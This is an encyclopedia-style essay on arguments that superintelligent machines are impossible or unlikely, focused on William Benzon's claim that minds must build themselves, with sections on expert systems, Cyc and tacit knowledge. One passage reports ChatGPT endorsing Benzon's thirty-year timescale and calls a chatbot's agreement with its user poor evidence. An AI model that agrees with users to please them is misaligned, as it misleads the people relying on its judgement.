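# Arguments that superintelligent machines are impossible or very unlikely, and the claim that intelligence must build itself

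## What superintelligence means, and what it takes to argue against it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly outperforms the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Some well-informed people expect one within a few years, while others think one is impossible or very unlikely. The doubters give different reasons. William Benzon, an independent scholar, argued in 2014 that nobody can program superhuman knowledge into a computer, so a machine would have to build that knowledge from the inside, as a child does. Other critics cite theorems in logic or computers' lack of bodies, and some point out that extraordinary predictions rarely come true.

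The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts social skills, general wisdom and creative work in science among those fields. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a culture of living brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. The standard is high because the intellect must outperform the best people, not just the average person, and must do so in nearly every field. A machine that drafts contracts as well as a decent lawyer fails the first requirement, and a chess program fails the second, even though good ones beat every human alive.

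Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The exclusion has become harder to apply since then, because developers now run AI models in teams of a thousand or more. The definition allows for networked computers, so such a team could presumably count if it works as one intellect and keeps the ordinary abilities of a single intellect.

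Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches humans across the full range of intellectual tasks, though its exact definition is disputed. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, has described it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", one of several rival definitions included in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) call the term "frustratingly nebulous" and propose as a standard the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test AI systems with the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give to people, and combine the results into a score on which 100% means AGI. The systems of 2025 fell short of 100%. They were narrower overall than educated people, but far better at some tasks.

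So machines do not necessarily have to reach AGI before they exceed human ability. A machine can outperform the best humans in a dozen fields and still fail at something an ordinary adult finds easy. Such a failure shows that the machine is not yet AGI, but it shows little about how far the machine can go in the fields where it is already strong.

### How engineers make a modern AI system

A programmer decides each step of an ordinary program. A payroll program multiplies hours by a rate and subtracts tax because a programmer wrote instructions to do so, and a person supplied everything it contains about tax law. If the tax comes out wrong, somebody can find the faulty line and correct it.

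Engineers make a language model differently. They write a learning procedure and choose the data, and the procedure determines the rest. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has many billions of them. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first.

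The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is", and the network gives "Paris" a one in a thousand chance of coming next. An algorithm works out, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made "Paris" more likely, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. Models go through billions or trillions of examples this way, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. The fact about Paris ends up in the weights because it helped with prediction, without any programmer typing it in, and so do grammar, style and a good deal of what looks like reasoning.

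A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, partly on worked examples and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted towards whatever scored well. The score may come from people who say which answers they prefer, or from a verifier, which is anything that checks answers reliably, such as a proof checker or the rules of a game. In programming, for instance, a model can write many attempts at the same problem, software tests can check them all, and training then strengthens whatever produced the attempts that passed. This works even if nobody knows a solution beforehand, provided they have a way to recognise one.

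Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more computation each time the model runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent progress to this extra computation and to better training after the first stage, whereas earlier gains came mostly from making models bigger.

Developers turn a model into an agent by adding software that gives it tools, such as a memory, a web browser and a computer on which to run programs. A user sets a goal in plain language. The agent makes a plan, takes a step, looks at what happened and tries again, often for hours and with nobody watching. People still do a great deal, since they choose the data, the scoring and the tools, but they do not write the knowledge itself.

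By December 2026, agents of this kind can do work that would take skilled people days or much longer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in tests before its release in November, the company's model Claude Fable 5.2 answered two open questions about black holes, produced original designs for three electronic devices that worked, and in 30 hours put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which the model started from an empty folder, directed over 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days, and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop. AI has also helped to settle famous problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. Results in ordinary research work are more uneven.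 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents at the company finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, double the figure for March. Across tasks of all lengths, they succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the software that serves finished models to users.

### Four claims that sceptics make

People who doubt superintelligence often run several claims together, and so do the people who answer them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence soon, wrote *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* in reply to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The paper lists the theses the group disputes, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", which is the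 group's own summary of its opponents' view. A person could accept the slow spread and reject everything else on the list. "Meaningless" and "impossible" are also hard to reconcile, since a word has to mean something before anyone can show that the thing it names cannot exist.

The strongest claim is that superintelligent machines are impossible in principle, whatever the technology and however long people try. Anyone who makes this claim has to name a barrier, something that minds can do and machines cannot. A working superintelligence would refute the claim, but earlier evidence could weaken the case for it. If the supposed barrier is that machines cannot find original proofs, a single original proof by a machine would show that the barrier does not exist. That would refute the argument, but its conclusion could still be true because there might be some other barrier. Rising scores on tests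 that don't require the supposedly impossible ability are irrelevant.

A more modest critic grants that the laws of physics allow superintelligence but says that it is impossible in practice, perhaps because the data will run out or because the design is too complicated for anyone to find. A way past the obstacle, at a price somebody will pay, would count against this argument. Bostrom, who was not a sceptic, described one such obstacle in a 1998 paper. He reported that backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each weight, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, because training time rose dramatically with size. Developers have since used backpropagation to train the largest models in existence. The obstacle was real in 1998 and later went away, but others may not, so each one needs its own examination.

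Someone can also accept that superintelligence is possible but think it very unlikely. No single observation short of superintelligence itself would refute a low probability, but the doubter should raise their estimate after a run of developments that their own reasoning made improbable. Anyone who thought an AI system was very unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was wrong, and should ask whether they are using the same reasoning about superintelligence. The claim also needs a date. "One chance in a hundred by 2030" and "one chance in a hundred ever" are very different statements, and the passing of time can never confirm the second.

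The mildest claim is that superintelligence is possible but will come more slowly, or more unevenly, than enthusiasts predict. Current measurements bear directly on this claim. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that the tasks AI completes inside those companies are far shorter than benchmark-based forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. There is some evidence of unevenness too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on work relevant to AI research for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They had models design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also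 did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a verifier exists, and none exists for whether a research direction is promising. The claim would be weaker if AI's performance on work that calls for judgement began to catch up with its performance in coding and mathematics, or if its performance in the workplace began to improve as fast as its benchmark scores.

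Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide the field differently. They distinguish sceptics from "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and trace the disagreement to three questions: whether intelligence without biology is possible, over what period it makes sense to predict, and what path technology follows in the long run. Some transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think the change is inevitable, while others, such as Bostrom, think it is likely if certain conditions hold. Fisher and Severini stress how much those who claim inevitability have to prove. The same is surely true of those who claim impossibility, because both claims cover every possible future. Claims that superintelligence is probable, or that it will arrive slowly, are much easier to argue about.

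### Responsible scepticism

The philosopher Dan Williams, of the University of Sussex, thinks the best current doubts about superintelligence are all mild ones. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, starts from what he calls the superintelligence perspective. This is the view that AI systems will, within a few years, do most of the work of building better ones, that this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, will quickly produce machines far more capable than any person, and that the world will change radically soon afterwards. Each of these three claims combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale.

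Williams leans towards "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic admits that AI abilities are rising fast, acknowledges what systems can plainly do, and does not assume that human abilities rest on a mysterious mechanism no machine could replicate. In his view, such a sceptic can establish at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and less powerful, and social change more gradual than enthusiasts expect. The strongest arguments challenge the pace and extent of these developments but not their direction, and he knows of no knockdown argument even for that much.

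This is a fair description of much of the current debate, but it is partly true by definition. Williams reserves the word "responsible" for people who do not assume a barrier in principle, so no responsible sceptic relies on one. Some critics, including Benzon, argue for a barrier rather than merely assuming it, and their arguments should be judged on their reasoning, whether or not the critics are called responsible.

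A single passage can contain more than one such argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others, and that it can know only as much about the world as observation and experiment supply. The point about problems concerns whether "more intelligent than humans" means anything in general. The point about observation concerns where facts come from, and it could be right even if the other is wrong. Separated in this way, the main arguments against superintelligence are these:

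- A mind has to be built from the inside, so no outside designer can make a superhuman one.
- People cannot write superhuman knowledge into a machine, because they do not have it.
- Machine learning is too unlike a child's development to produce a mind.
- Knowledge that one mind has built cannot be copied into another, which must build its own.
- A system trained on human work cannot surpass that work.
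- Self-improvement runs out, because each gain makes the next one harder.
- Real knowledge requires experiments, a body or even life.
- Mathematical theorems prove that no machine can match the human mind.
- Intelligence is not a single quantity, so general superiority to humans is not a coherent idea.
- Extraordinary predictions rarely come true, so superintelligence deserves very low odds until it appears.

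## The argument that a mind must be built from the inside

William Benzon made this argument in two posts on his blog, New Savanna, in September 2014. The longer one, *Redefining the Coming Singularity* (2014), is now dated May 2017, but it is almost certainly the original post, because its URL is from September 2014 and it contains the sentence that the other post quotes. In it, Benzon predicts that superintelligent computers "aren't going to happen in the foreseeable future, if ever". He writes that any such machine would have to construct its knowledge "from the inside", because nobody has the engineering knowledge to program it in.

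Benzon explained the phrase in *What's it mean, minds are built from the inside?* (28 September 2014). A programmer studies some area of work, models it and turns the model into code. Benzon calls this position "transcendental", meaning that the programmer stands outside and above both the computer and the subject. Nobody has ever stood in that position towards a human mind. Parents and teachers give a child plenty to learn from, but they can't write arithmetic directly into the child's mind.

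His reasoning comes to four steps:

1. The only intelligent minds anyone knows of are human minds, and they build themselves from the inside.
2. Nobody is going to program superhuman knowledge into a machine.
3. So a superintelligent machine would have to build its knowledge from the inside.
4. So superintelligent machines are very unlikely or impossible.

The opening step carries less weight than it seems to. Human beings are a single example, and one example of how minds arise cannot show that there is no other way. But Benzon can do without it. If nobody programs the knowledge in, the machine has to get it somehow, and learning is the obvious way. (It could perhaps copy the knowledge from another machine, but the first superintelligence would have no equal to copy from.)

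Having to build a skill from the inside does not make it impossible to acquire. Nobody can program a person to play the piano at concert standard, yet many people have built that skill for themselves. So Benzon's conclusion follows only if machines cannot build knowledge this way, or if they can but will not surpass human beings by doing so. He does not state either as a premise, though he sometimes writes as if he believed that learning would leave machines less capable than people.

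Idle Words' sceptical talk *Superintelligence* raises the milder possibility that learning would take machines a very long time. The speaker had to grow up, go to school and attend university before giving the talk. The speaker points out that anyone who expects a machine to improve itself rapidly has to believe that it could move to a new design "without having to re-learn everything on a human timescale". Progress would be slow if each new version needed its own education, but a machine that took twenty years to educate could still end up superintelligent.

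### What Benzon concedes

Benzon himself thinks machines can build knowledge from the inside. His example is a neural network that learns to recognise faces or speech sounds. Engineers supply equipment that turns light or sound into a signal, and a learning routine then sets the network's weights. Anyone can print the weights out, but they mean almost nothing to a human reader. Benzon says they make sense only from the inside, so the programmer can no longer look at the program from outside and understand it completely. He concludes that a computer with vast knowledge will have to learn it "just like we do". His account describes how such a machine could come about, and it contradicts the premise that machines cannot learn in this way.

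The opacity of a model's weights does not show that the model lacks knowledge either. People cannot read the details of one another's knowledge, but they still accept that other people know things.

*What’s it mean, minds are built from the inside?* contains no argument for the remaining premise, that learning cannot take machines past humans. Benzon asks how much a computer could learn in this way and replies, "We don't know." He also leaves open whether two computers could share what they had learned by exchanging their internal states directly. He doubts that human brains could do so, but people design computers and did not design brains, so "perhaps things will go differently". He is more confident that reading would not be enough and that the machine would have to act in the world, possibly with a robot body, but a machine might meet that requirement.

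The same post describes the prospect of superintelligence as "somewhere between very unlikely to impossible", which is a much stronger claim than "We don't know". One could argue that an extraordinary prediction deserves low odds until there is evidence for it, but that is a separate argument, and it would apply equally well if minds were built from the outside. The post ends by predicting that a machine like the ship's computer in *Star Trek* would amaze people without being superintelligent. Today's conversational agents are already fairly close to that description, and the post doesn't explain why development should stop there.

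*Redefining the Coming Singularity* does offer one more reason for doubt, which is that we don't understand intelligence well enough. Engineers can plan a crewed flight to Mars because they understand the physics and have already flown people to the Moon, but Benzon knows of no concept of intelligence clear enough to support a comparable plan. This was true in 2014 and arguably still is, but it counts only against building a mind to a plan. Benzon himself recounts how speech recognition improved once engineers stopped coding their knowledge of language into programs and let the programs learn from recordings. The engineers built a better recogniser this way without first developing a better theory of speech.

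### Cognitive ranks

Benzon also has a theory of how thinking develops, which makes a stronger case against programming than his remark about missing engineering knowledge, since that remark could go out of date. The theory draws on the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children acquire new ways of reasoning as well as facts, and that each way of reasoning builds on the one before. A five-year-old could memorise any number of facts and still not think like a ten-year-old. Benzon notes that psychologists have since modified many of Piaget's proposals, but he regards the broad outline as uncontroversial.

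Piaget used the term "reflective abstraction" for the step from one way of reasoning to the next, in which a person begins to think about something they previously only used. For example, a child uses addition to work out a bill. Later the child notices that the order of the numbers makes no difference, and is now thinking about addition itself.

Piaget applied the idea to the history of science and mathematics as well as to children. Benzon and the late David Hays, with whom he began working as a graduate student in the 1970s, extended it to whole cultures. They proposed that human thought has passed through four "cognitive ranks", each with its own mechanism for handling abstract ideas and a medium that makes the mechanism routine:

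| Rank | Medium | Mechanism | Kind of thinking | Emerged, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speech | Metaphor | Abstraction | 50,000 years ago |
| 2 | Writing | Defining words with other words | Rationalization | 5,000 years ago |
| 3 | Calculation | Algorithm | Theory | 500 years ago |
| 4 | Computing | Control | Model | 50 years ago |

Aristotle's philosophy belongs to Rank 2. Rank 3 began in the Renaissance and produced science up to the late nineteenth century, which Benzon and Hays understand as a search for the one true theory of nature. Rank 4 thinkers, perhaps beginning with Darwin, can entertain many rival theories at once. With each advance, Benzon writes, "The new thinker can think about what the old thinker thought with." A culture's rank is set by the most advanced thinking that an influential group in it does routinely, so a culture can be Rank 4 even if most of its people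 don't think at that rank.

He calls these changes singularities, a word the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann had used for a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. People before such a change cannot imagine life after it, and no one can fully express the new ideas in the old terms. Science journalists produce rough translations, but readers who know only these can't do much with the ideas.

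This suggests an argument that Benzon does not quite spell out. Engineers who think at Rank 4 and want to program Rank 5 thinking into a machine would have to specify it in Rank 4 concepts, which could capture only a rough approximation. If they had Rank 5 concepts, they would already be thinking at Rank 5, and the machine would merely match them. So nobody can specify in advance a kind of thinking more advanced than their own.

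The theory behind this is suggestive but not well established. It rests on four cases, and Benzon describes the dates as crude order-of-magnitude estimates. The oldest societies left only bones and artefacts, so he and Hays had to infer how their members thought from modern studies of people without writing. Many anthropologists would also object to ranking whole cultures. But the point about specification doesn't depend on Benzon's history or the ranks, since nobody in 1850 could have written a specification for quantum mechanics.

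### Whether the theory shuts machines out

Darwin reached Rank 4 thinking even though his teachers could not have specified it. If Benzon and Hays are right, every rank after the first arose this way, in people whose teachers did not have it. A pupil can therefore reach a new kind of thinking that the teacher cannot describe. Anyone who believes the pupil has to be human needs a further reason, which the theory does not supply.

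Benzon's own descriptions of the theory do not rule out superintelligent machines. Benzon (2014), a guide to the theory that he first drafted in 2003, states that nothing in it limits the number of ranks, and treats the Singularity that Ray Kurzweil and others predict as "another rank". He thinks further evolution is possible, though not inevitable. He and Hays would have been happy to see computer simulations of the mental mechanisms they proposed, which suggests they did not think machines were incapable of having them, but he admits that neither the technology nor their own thinking was up to it. Benzon also acknowledges that the theory explains little about what moves a culture from one rank to the next, so nobody can use it to work out which kinds of system can make these moves.

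The theory does suggest that a learner cannot skip ranks. Benzon insists that a machine would have to work through all four in order, as people do during their education, beginning with an infant's world of sensation and movement. As far as he knows, nobody has gone straight from grade school to quantum mechanics. Speed would not help, since a machine that did Aristotle's physics very fast would still be doing Aristotle's physics. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed in 2006 to take a machine through Piaget's stages, but Benzon thought that success would produce only "a boisterous adolescent with ridiculously fast calculating skills".

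Benzon is right about speed. But humanity took perhaps 50,000 years to invent the four ranks, and a student now gets through them in about twenty years because the books and teachers already exist. Machines can use the same books. A language model was never an infant, and its pretraining mixes children's stories and physics textbooks more or less at random, yet Claude Fable 5.2 has answered open questions about black holes. Whether such a model climbs the ranks during training or doesn't need to, the supposed requirement has not kept machines from doing Rank 4 science. Benzon could answer that knowledge from books is never deep, but he would then be relying on his view about reading rather than on the ranks.

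Rank 5 is a harder test, because no textbook for it exists. Benzon expected young researchers to reach it by "thinking about the mechanisms their teachers thought with", and then to build "(post)computing systems" on Rank 5 ideas. These systems would have both a highly structured conceptual architecture and the ability to learn new concepts. His theory therefore allows for remarkable new machines, but he doubted that they would quickly become superintelligent, since a machine would have to overtake people who were themselves still advancing.

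On Benzon's dates, Rank 2 came about 45,000 years after Rank 1, Rank 3 came 4,500 years after that, and Rank 4 another 450 years later. If the pattern held, Rank 5 would have followed after 45 years, roughly five years before he was writing. He does not believe the pattern can hold, because people have to think a new system into existence and need time to get beyond the one they grew up with. If he is right, human thought will not advance that quickly, which makes it easier for machines to catch up. It is unknown whether machines would face the same delay, since they do not spend twenty years growing up with an older way of thinking.

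A superintelligence also probably does not need Rank 5. Benzon defines superintelligence as surpassing human intelligence "in a broad and fundamental way", and a new rank would certainly be fundamental. But Bostrom's definition does not require a fundamental difference, so a machine that did Rank 4 physics, biology, law and everything else far better than the leading people in each field would qualify, even if it never invented a new kind of thinking.

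The economist Robin Hanson, whom Benzon quotes in support on this point, does not share Benzon's conclusion. Hanson finds it plausible that machines will eventually be better than people at pretty much all mental tasks, but he finds it hard to accept that a single machine could go within weeks from feeble to powerful enough to take over the world.

### Three senses of "self-built"

Part of the argument's appeal comes from the ambiguity of "built from the inside". The phrase can mean at least three things, and Benzon switches between them in the post of 28 September without saying so.

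When Benzon discusses neural networks, he means that their knowledge is learned in training, not written in by hand. Every language model is self-built in this sense. On this reading, his third step is quite reasonable, because a machine that nobody can program will have to learn. But the premise that machines cannot learn is plainly false. A serious doubt remains about whether learning can make machines more intelligent than people, because language models learn mostly from text that people wrote.

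When he also demands that a machine build things, talk with others and conduct experiments, he is closer to asking for a self-taught machine, one whose knowledge comes from its own trials and not from human records. Current systems do some of this. Reinforcement learning on software tests, for example, can lead a model to solutions that nobody showed it. This matters most for the premise that machines cannot surpass humans, because a system that learns by trial is not limited to what people have already written down. The premise still stands, for now, in areas where a system's results cannot be checked automatically. But it is unclear why a superintelligence should have to be entirely self-taught, since physicists get most of what they know from books and colleagues and add a little of their own.

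Benzon uses the strongest sense of "build" when he describes how a human mind begins. Neurons are living cells from the start, he writes, and each one is "just trying to survive", like an ant that knows nothing about the larger order of its colony. A mind made of such cells is self-producing, meaning that it makes and maintains its own body and its goals come from staying alive. No AI system does this. People manufacture the chips, pay for the electricity and choose what to train for. So if "build" means this, the premise that machines cannot build themselves from the inside is true of all current AI.

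But the third step then fails. Nobody can program superhuman knowledge into a machine, but it does not follow that the machine must grow its own body. Even the human brain did not build itself entirely, because, as Benzon says, evolution "designed" it over millions of years to operate in a certain world. Engineers do a comparable job when they choose a network's structure and learning procedure. A critic could still argue that only living things can really think or know, but that would need a separate argument. No single meaning of "from the inside" makes Benzon's whole argument work, because the third step follows only if the phrase means "learned", and machines are incapable of it only if it means something close to "self-producing".

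### Benzon after large language models

Benzon's tone had changed by February 2026, when he wrote in *The Paradox of Contemporary AI* that the previous fifteen years of machine learning were a "profound" intellectual success that had brought the world to the threshold of a new era. He credited the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models, but held that existing designs are not sufficient, citing the psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever in support.

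His main complaint is now about how the field works. In *The Paradox of Contemporary AI @3QD* (2026), he argues that the success of language models has produced an intellectual monoculture, and that researchers will find further progress much harder because they have fewer ideas to draw on. This could well slow progress if transformers reach a limit, but it would not make superintelligence impossible, because researchers could then return to the ideas they had neglected.

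Benzon also gives a rough timescale. *Brave New World*, a post from March 2026, compares the arrival of language models to Columbus's landing in the Caribbean in 1492, more than three centuries before Lewis and Clark crossed North America to the Pacific in 1805. Benzon expects AI to move faster than that, but he is thinking of "30 years or more, not one or two bright ideas away". He does not claim to know what people will have at the end of that time. This position is much more open than his 2014 verdict, although he does not withdraw that verdict in the post.

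The case for thirty years is weak. The post supports it with precedents, such as the half-century between Alan Turing's theoretical machine of 1936 and the personal computer, and the forty years between the structure of DNA and genome sequencing. ChatGPT supplied these after telling Benzon that his horizon sounded realistic, and a chatbot's agreement with its user is poor evidence. The precedents are real, but in all of them people did the research. AI agents already do part of the research at OpenAI, and if machines take over more of it, the precedents will overstate how long the work takes. How much they overstate it depends largely on whether AI gets better at the parts of research that are hard to check.

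## Why knowledge cannot be written in by hand, and whether that matters

A lot of evidence supports Benzon's premise that nobody will program superhuman knowledge into a machine. Researchers spent decades trying to program in ordinary human knowledge, and they did fairly well in narrow subjects but badly everywhere else.

### Expert systems

In the 1970s and 1980s, an engineer who wanted a program to have specialist knowledge usually built an expert system. The engineer interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into if-then rules, and added an inference engine, which is a general program that applies whichever rules fit the facts. A toy version for a car that will not start might have three rules:

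1. If the engine does not turn and the headlights are dim, then the battery is weak.
2. If the battery is weak and more than five years old, then replace it.
3. If the battery is weak and no more than five years old, then recharge it.

Suppose a driver reports that the engine does not turn, the headlights are dim and the battery is two years old. Rule 1 fits, so the inference engine adds "the battery is weak" to its list of facts. Rule 3 now fits, so the program advises the driver to recharge the battery. It can also justify this advice by listing the rules it used.

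Now suppose the headlights are dim because mud covers them. A mechanic would notice and wipe them, but the program has no rule about mud, so it gives the same advice as before. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) called this problem brittleness. They quoted John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who observed that expert systems were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not recognise their own limits.

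An engineer can always add a rule about mud, but the rules start to conflict as they multiply. Some builders gave each rule a number for how certain it was. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), a later article with the same short title, describes how these builders ended up adjusting the fourth and fifth decimal places so that one rule would narrowly override another. This becomes unmanageable when dozens of people are making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

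Getting the rules out of people was also slow, a problem Lenat and colleagues called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. They blamed both problems on the programs' lack of general knowledge. People make sense of a new fact by relating it to what they already know, but a program that knows almost nothing else needs somebody to spell everything out.

### Cyc

The computer scientist Doug Lenat left Stanford in 1984 to supply that general knowledge. Through his project, Cyc, he aimed to write down the common sense that encyclopaedias leave out because every reader already has it. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat thought that about a million such statements would be enough for the program to acquire the rest, from the mid-1990s,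 through reading and machine learning. He recalled that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd started "knowing we had little chance of success".

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. If a sentence mentions leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that the head is the horse's, because horses have heads and barns do not. A staff member would note this, generalise it to "animals have heads", and add that two horses do not share a head and that a horse keeps the same one for life. The staff then translated each statement into formal logic and checked it by hand.

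Cyc could combine such statements to answer questions that nobody had anticipated. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The relevant rules are that:

- a daughter is one of a person's children;
- people love their children;
- anyone who sees an event knows who did what;
- a first step is a significant accomplishment;
- a significant accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy;
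- people smile when something makes them happy.

In logic, the second rule is (∀x)(∀y)((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)), where ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines rules until it reaches a contradiction. The first two rules imply that people love their daughters, so this person loves this girl. The person also knows that she has walked, which is an accomplishment, so the person is happy and smiles. That contradicts the assumption, so the program answers yes and can print the whole chain of reasoning. Because each rule has exceptions, the result is a strong argument, not a proof.

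By 1995 the Cyc team had written about a million statements in roughly 100 person-years of work. By 2023 Cyc had tens of millions of statements and had taken 2,000 person-years. Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the mid-1990s, puts spending at $100 million in the first decade and at "hundreds of millions" over more than thirty years. Liu's highly critical history, *Cyc*, gives totals of 30 million rules and $200 million.

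These figures suggest that Cyc never reached the critical mass. The team averaged about 10,000 statements per person-year up to 1995 and, by Liu's total, about 15,000 over the whole project. Lenat warned against reading much into the number of statements, since one general rule can replace a million particular ones, and some of the later work went into making the program reason faster. But if Cyc had begun to learn on its own in the mid-1990s, as he hoped, the rate should have risen far more.

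Cyc did find some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that the company Lucid was using it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies and to look for insider trading at financial firms. It once inferred that two people knew each other because they had sat side by side. Lenat spoke of Cyc's "doneness" and said that most of the knowledge it still lacked was specialized. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence.

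Cyc was a single, secretive project, so its record cannot prove that hand-coding must fail. Part of the difficulty was reasoning with the rules rather than writing them. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc's general theorem prover was so slow that over a million queries in a row timed out, and the team eventually switched it off and relied on over 1,100 specialised reasoners. Even so, Cyc was a serious attempt that took 2,000 person-years, and it fell well short of an ordinary adult's common sense. Hand-coding more than the best experts know would be harder still, because nobody has that knowledge to write down.

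### Knowledge that people cannot state

Some knowledge is hard to write in by hand, however many people work on it. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do so. This is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension*, "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). Even Lenat and Marcus concede that English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener.

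Another philosopher, Hubert Dreyfus, applied the idea to AI in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and later in the book *What Computers Can't Do*. According to Brewminate's *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized*, he argued that much human knowledge is tacit, so nobody can articulate it and put it into a program. The leaders of RAND's AI project called the report nonsense and opposed its publication. Cyc's later troubles suggest that he had a point. But from the 1950s onwards AI had two rival research programmes, one that tried to represent the world in formal symbols and one that tried to simulate networks of neurons (Dreyfus 1991). His argument is a good objection to the first but has little force against the second, since the builder of a neural network does not have to articulate what it learns.

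The computer scientist Peter Denning, known for his early work on computer memory, has now revived the argument against neural networks as well. Denning (2027), in *Turing's Mistake*, holds that computers will probably never reach human-level intelligence. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that he thinks machine learning cannot capture: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, skilled performance, and culture. He treats Cyc as confirmation that much of what makes people experts cannot be stated in propositions. The underlying difficulty, which he calls the representation problem, goes roughly as follows:

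1. A computer can work only on data and instructions that are in a physical form it can process.
2. People cannot put tacit knowledge into words or symbols, and they do not know what to measure in the body to find it.
3. So people cannot encode tacit knowledge for a computer.
4. So computers cannot have human tacit knowledge.
5. Human-level intelligence depends on that knowledge, so computers will not reach it.

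The first three steps are reasonable, at least if "encode" means writing the knowledge down. The fourth does not follow from them without the further assumption that knowledge can get into a computer only if a person encodes it. But computers can also acquire knowledge through training.

### How machines acquire what nobody stated

To train a network to recognise cats, engineers collect many photographs and label each one "cat" or "not cat". The computer receives each photograph as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, and the label contains no information about whiskers or ears. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels, and a well-trained network can then recognise cats in new photographs. The engineers encoded the examples but never had to describe what a cat looks like. The trained network also satisfies Denning's first step, because the computer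 can process its weights.

Grammar is similar. English speakers say "a lovely old French clock" and would find "a French old lovely clock" very odd, but most could not state the rule for ordering the adjectives. Language models learned the same order by predicting text from millions of people who followed the rule without stating it.

Lenat gave a good test of common sense. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. He wrote in 1995 that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such questions. Language models now handle sentences like these routinely, even though they learned from statistical patterns in text. Lenat was right that the task takes knowledge of how police and demonstrators behave. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and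 His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees with him that AI needs a great deal of knowledge of the world. But Lenat was wrong to think that people would have to write in so much of it before machines could learn the rest.

Learned common sense can be patchy, though. Lenat and Marcus describe a 2023 exchange in which ChatGPT said that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Cyc's chains of explicit rules were meant to prevent this sort of inconsistency. The example shows that a system can acquire knowledge without using it reliably. This is a real weakness, but it is different from being unable to acquire knowledge.

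Denning's example of skilled performance is a virtuoso violinist who cannot tell a pupil how to play as he does. Pupils still become violinists by listening, copying and practising. If a machine cannot, the reason must be something other than the teacher's inability to explain, such as the machine's lack of a living body, which Denning also emphasises.

He also grants most of what the reply depends on. He thinks neural networks will form their own tacit knowledge, which people will be unable to read, just as machines cannot read ours: "We are aliens across an uncrossable divide." So he accepts that machines can know things nobody put into words, but denies that they can have *human* tacit knowledge or that theirs will amount to human-level general intelligence.

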